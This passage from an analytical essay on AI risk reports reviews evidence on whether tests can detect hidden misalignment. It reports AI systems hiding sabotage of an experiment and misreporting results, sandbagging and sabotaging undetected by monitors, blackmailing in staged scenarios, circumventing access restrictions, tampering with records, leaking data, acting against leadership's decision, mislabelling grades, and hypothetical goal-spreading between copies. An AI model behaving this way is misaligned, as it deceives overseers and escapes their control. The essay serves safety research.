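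Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current evidence doesn't strongly support such claims. Companies cite tests of whether models can conceal things, and exercises in which auditors look for misalignment that colleagues have planted in a model, but Redwood thinks neither is strong evidence that an assessment would catch real misalignment. It raises the same objection to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, so an outside review may have the same weakness as a developer's own.

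A simpler objection is that Anthropic has missed behaviour that no model was trying to hide. thezvi notes that Anthropic discovered Claude's three hacks only when trouble at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. The hacks happened during evaluations, which are monitored differently from internal use, but the delay still undermines the claim that Anthropic would surely have noticed serious misbehaviour.

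One reply is that the incidents are better evidence of poor monitoring than of skilled concealment, because the models left evidence in the records and reviewers found it once they looked. Redwood Research also suggests that a model may need strong covert abilities for hidden goals to survive training, which would otherwise tend to expose and remove them. If so, evidence that a model is bad at hiding things is also evidence that it has no hidden goals. Redwood also considers catastrophe from models at the level of Mythos unlikely even before looking at the assessments. But that judgment depends on the level of ability, so a developer can't simply reuse it for a model well beyond Mythos.

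### What "low" means

Anthropic doesn't give a strict scale for "very low", "low" and "medium". thezvi is inclined to call the August risk medium, but without a scale it's hard to tell whether he thinks the risk is higher than Anthropic does or just uses the words differently. The step from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Rating risks in words instead of numbers also makes it hard to add them up and check the total. Anthropic separately concludes that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". Since the total includes this risk, thezvi argues, it couldn't have been "very low" anyway.

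Anthropic could give a range even though it has good reason not to give a single number such as 0.0004, which would imply knowledge it doesn't have. "Probably between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100" is as uncertain as "very low", but readers could see that its upper end is above a threshold of 1 in 1,000. If staff disagree, the company could publish each person's range. Even a comparison without numbers is useful. Readers could tell from "higher than for previous models" that the risk was rising, which they couldn't learn from an assumption that never changes.

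### Who makes the estimate

Anthropic sells the models it rates, so it gains from a low risk rating. Even if its staff are honest, they choose which routes to catastrophe to analyse, when to stop looking for problems and how much uncertainty to admit, and each choice could slightly favour a low rating. Pessimistic inputs leave less room for this bias when a regulator sets them, for example by fixing p at 1.

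Outside review reduces the problem. Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR both examined the pilot, and METR found that the redactions in the report on Opus 4.6 hadn't greatly influenced its conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, the trust hadn't requested a review of the August report, even though the rating rose in that report.

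Anthropic also publishes facts that count against it, including its own mistakes. thezvi, who found several of the August arguments weaker than he had expected, still gives the company credit for disclosing alarming information it didn't have to reveal. Readers can use those facts to reach a higher estimate of the risk, as he did, but they can't do the same with problems that Anthropic hasn't found or has chosen to leave out.

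The nuclear industry has the same conflict of interest. Reactor operators and their suppliers do the calculations and also profit from a favourable answer. But the regulator sets the temperature limit and has to accept the method before an operator can rely on it, and public money paid for many of the experiments behind the method. Anthropic, by contrast, makes the estimate, sets the standard for an acceptable risk and supplies most of the data.

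## What testing has shown about hidden and changing propensities

How far a developer should trust an estimate of p depends on whether tests can tell a model that hides bad intentions from one that has none, and whether the dispositions of tested models carry over to the next model. Researchers have learned a good deal about both questions since 2025, but mostly by studying lesser misbehaviour such as cheating, exceeding permissions and misreporting work. They still have to infer how often a model would attempt something catastrophic.

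### Recognizing a test

To behave well only in tests, a model must be able to tell tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 records of evaluations from 333 records of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, though Anthropic's lowest scorer was also its smallest model, so size may explain part of the rise in that family.

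These scores show what models can do when asked directly. Models may notice less when nobody asks, and they may not always answer honestly, so researchers also look for mentions of testing in the reasoning that models write before they act. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found a similar rise in reasoning about graders and tests across successive versions of OpenAI's o3.

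*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its environments. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six openly available models, and the classifiers could separate test prompts from deployment prompts with scores above 0.7. The models' internal activity therefore contains information that distinguishes tests from deployment, whether or not the models use it.

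*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. In a staged scenario that gave it a motive for blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated, it did so in about 7% of runs. The experiment covers one older model in one artificial scenario, but it shows that a result of zero can depend on the model recognizing the test.

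Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better, though. In another of their scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent at a fictional AI lab and objects to an experiment that would stop a model from withdrawing its consent to training. In one run it secretly altered the experiment so that the planned change had no effect, reported a normal result, and admitted what it had done only when a colleague asked precise questions. Gemini intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs. It suspected a test in 12 runs, more than any other model did, and intervened secretly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to show whether suspicion made any difference.

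### Better results that are harder to interpret

The same difficulty affects the tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it had a motive to falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This drop may overstate the improvement, because Astra often mentioned being evaluated. Across Apollo's tests, it did so in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the highest setting.

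Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an earlier case in which an outside evaluator gave no assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

OpenAI tried to get round the problem by making the test resemble real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Sol and Astra each continue them, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged serious misalignment, such as deleting data without asking, in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI dropped every case in which either model had mentioned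 evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

This is better evidence than a staged temptation, and it makes it unlikely that Astra behaves well only when it says it is being tested. But it can't rule out that Astra recognizes tests without mentioning them. OpenAI also judged misalignment in this simulation from the models' written reasoning, which has become less revealing.

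In its safety overview of 3 September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information into its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. When testers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without setting off OpenAI's internal monitors. The company had seen no sign that Astra hid its reasoning in unrelated text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. According to the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability was also "significantly lower" when monitors saw everything, including the model's actions.

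OpenAI released Astra anyway because its alignment results were better than Sol's. That argument is reasonable only to the extent that the results don't depend on monitoring Astra's reasoning. Some don't, such as the honeypot test described earlier, in which evaluators counted attacks on forbidden systems and Astra made none. But serious flags could have fallen partly because Astra's reasoning gave the monitor less to notice.

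The cause is still unclear. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which it hadn't seen in earlier models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, a change to the model's architecture, also alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

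Bad results can be just as hard to interpret as good ones. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software projects that weren't part of the task. When the instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know whether Astra would have attacked a target it thought was real. But the result does show that Astra's clean record in OpenAI's honeypots didn't extend to another set of hard hacking tasks.

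### Auditors who know the answer exists

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting a bad disposition in a model themselves and checking whether auditors find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

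An automated investigator, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the tested model to continue. Its average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received more rigorous training against confessing.

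Results varied widely around these averages. Using conversation alone, the investigator found one behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs. It found scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model that had it. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words raised that to 14 of 16. When an audit misses something for a systematic reason, repeating it therefore helps a developer little, but trying a different tool may help a lot. The investigator also sometimes had the evidence it needed but misinterpreted it, as when it read summaries describing a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic and concluded that the model tended to flatter users.

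People have sometimes done better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had planted in a model. But in another exercise, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify which ones were underperforming on purpose.

Suppose an auditor with one of these success rates never raises a false alarm. If it finds 58% of misaligned models, a clean audit lowers p from 0.1 to about 0.045. If it finds only 22.2%, p falls to about 0.08. Both figures are optimistic, because the more honest models an auditor flags by mistake, the weaker the evidence from a clean audit. *AuditBench* can't measure the false alarm rate, because every model in it had a hidden behavior to find.

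Planted behaviours also may not represent natural ones well. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces, so misalignment that arises during ordinary training could be harder to find. But their investigator used a small model, and a stronger one with the same tools might do better.

The model that grades an automated test can also be unreliable. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions in 18 transcripts of refusals on ethical grounds. When the prompt said that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt said instead that the wrong label would discourage refusals, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. Models from other companies were wrong in 1.1% to 14.4% of cases under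 the first prompt, though the researchers had chosen topics that bear on Claude models' values. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mostly because it then declined to give a label. Developers can fix much of this with better instructions, but a grader that shares the tested model's values may mislabel the behaviour it is supposed to report.

The evidence on whether tests can expose hidden intentions moderately favours developers who assume bad intent and rely on limits to what a model can do. Newer models are better at recognizing tests, and auditors miss many planted behaviours even in models much weaker than Astra. Still, the evidence doesn't support p = 1. Audits that find between a fifth and three fifths of planted behaviours can justify a lower estimate, though on their own they can't justify one as low as one in a thousand.

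A blind trial like the one Wasil and colleagues proposed could settle much of this if researchers used frontier-sized models, let the misalignment arise from badly designed rewards, and repeated the trial at several levels of capability. If auditors kept finding most of the misaligned models with few false alarms, developers could give best estimates of p much more weight. If auditors did worse as the models became more capable, a clean audit of an untested model would be little evidence that it was aligned. The trial still couldn't test auditors against a model that hides its aims better than any researchers know how to make.

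### The model OpenAI didn't release

Astra mostly behaved better than Sol. When something such as an access restriction blocked a task in OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to get round it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. In simulated office work without special instructions about asking for approval, the share of tasks with harmful outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. However, monitors flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. Still, a developer who extrapolated from these results would have expected the next version to be at least as well behaved.

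On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. According to The Wall Street Journal's report, which thezvi quotes, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

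The new model was better at completing difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. This suggests how a disposition can get worse without anyone intending it. If developers reward a model for persisting when it meets an obstacle, it may also learn to persist when the obstacle is a rule. OpenAI hadn't yet established that this was the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to investigate and to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

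This case counts against any argument that a new model is safe because its predecessor was. The two models came from the same company within weeks of each other, and the later one was worse, though it's hard to say by how much because Jain's published remarks include no rates. The case also counts against the view that tests reveal nothing about a new model, because OpenAI's tests found the regression before the public could use the model. It is weaker evidence that tests would catch a model that was trying to pass them, because GPT-6.1 Astra misled people about its work in tests designed to detect that.

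The decision also shows why public releases can make a company's successive models look more alike than they are. If companies release only the models that pass their tests, the released models will resemble one another more than all the models the companies train. Anyone who estimates ε from a company's record therefore needs to count the models it withheld. Outsiders may not know about those models unless the company discloses them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

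### Four versions of Claude Opus

Lynch and colleagues provide a longer series. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and used another model to judge the results. In the first column below, the model stopped or altered the experiment at the fictional AI lab without permission. In the second, it changed company records to help the founder of a failing company hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In the third, it leaked confidential information from an AI company that was overstating a model's safety.

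| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with records | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Unlike Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of these models hid its interference with the experiment. The rates show no steady trend from one version to the next. Some of the variation is noise, and Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. The difference between 13 for Opus 4.6 and 2 for Opus 4.7 is hard to attribute to chance, though, because their 95% intervals (roughly 43% to 82% and 3% to 30%) do not overlap. The more serious problem is that the researchers searched for scenarios that produced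 failures, and developed this one mainly using Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model with a low rate might fail as often as the others in a scenario designed around its own weaknesses.

Which version did best also depended on the scenario, and a single "alignment" score would hide this. Opus 4.7 interfered with the experiment least often but leaked most often, though the difference in leaks could easily be chance. In the grading study, it mislabelled 83.3% of transcripts, compared with 62.2% for Opus 4.6.

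There is little evidence of a simple relation between ability and misbehaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, but the size of the effect varied greatly between models. Astra was far more capable than Sol and mostly behaved better. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than Astra at completing complex tasks but behaved worse.

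These findings support a cautious estimate that gives evidence from earlier models partial weight. There is fairly strong evidence that dispositions can change between neighbouring versions, so ε shouldn't be close to zero just because a model is only slightly more capable than the last. Changes in what developers reward may matter as much as changes in ability. There is much weaker evidence that larger steps bring larger changes, which is the assumption behind making ε grow with distance. The findings provide almost no evidence about whether rare, catastrophic dispositions change in the same way as common, minor ones.

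A developer could test that assumption by fixing a set of tests in advance, predicting each new model's results from those of its predecessors, and publishing the errors, including those for models it never released. It could also train several copies of one base model with different rewards, and compare them with models of different sizes trained with the same rewards. If the errors grew with the difference in capability, the developer would have reason to tie ε to capability. If they depended mostly on the rewards, a small gain in capability would offer little reassurance. OpenAI has a good opportunity to start, because it plans to reuse the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra.

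### Misalignment that begins after release

Both questions assume that a model has the same dispositions after release as it had during testing. In another run of the leaking scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 found evidence that the fictional company was about to exaggerate a model's resistance to misuse. Claude reported this to the leadership, who told it to drop the matter, and it replied that the decision was theirs. A test that ended there would have recorded good behaviour. But then a colleague resigned, the evidence disappeared from a shared drive, and Claude tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, Claude encouraged a frightened employee to raise the matter with other companies and helped her write the post.

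Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a more dangerous possibility. A model with mostly harmless motives might adopt a harmful goal in a rare situation, perhaps while working on an unusually ambitious task. It could then pass the goal to other copies of itself through shared files or messages. Copies with a long-term goal would have a reason to spread it, since success would be more likely with more copies working towards it.

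Such a model wouldn't need to deceive anyone during testing, because it wouldn't have the harmful goal yet. Suppose a situation that triggers the goal occurs in one in a million sessions. A test of 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of 10 million sessions would include about ten. These might cause only ten small incidents if the goal disappears at the end of each session, but one may be enough to cause serious harm if the goal spreads beyond its session.

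There is little direct evidence so far. Redwood Research's main example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, apparently partly because it was picking up its own earlier posts and other people's reactions. Redwood considers this kind of spread the most plausible way for models to start consistently working against their developers in the near term. It still thinks this is quite unlikely with current models, because they are poor at long-term planning and at avoiding notice, but it expects these limits to offer less protection as models improve.

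Of the company reports that Redwood examined, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos Preview discussed the danger explicitly, and its overall risk assessment didn't mention the danger again. Redwood wants such reports to consider whether a model's motives will remain stable throughout a deployment. It doubts that a developer can infer stability from earlier deployments in which nothing spread, because greater ability is what would make spreading possible.

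This possibility gives developers a reason to keep p above what even a perfect test before release would suggest, and to keep monitoring the model afterwards. It also makes the loss of readable reasoning in Astra more serious, since monitors would have to notice a change that no earlier test could have found. Researchers could measure the danger by running many copies of a model for weeks in a sealed simulation with shared files and memory. They would give one copy a harmless but unusual goal, such as preferring a particular file format, and count how many others adopted it. They would also test every copy's behaviour at the start and end. If the goal regularly died out and the two sets of results matched, tests before release would deserve more trust. If the goal spread, developers would have to treat tests before release as evidence about only the first days of a deployment.
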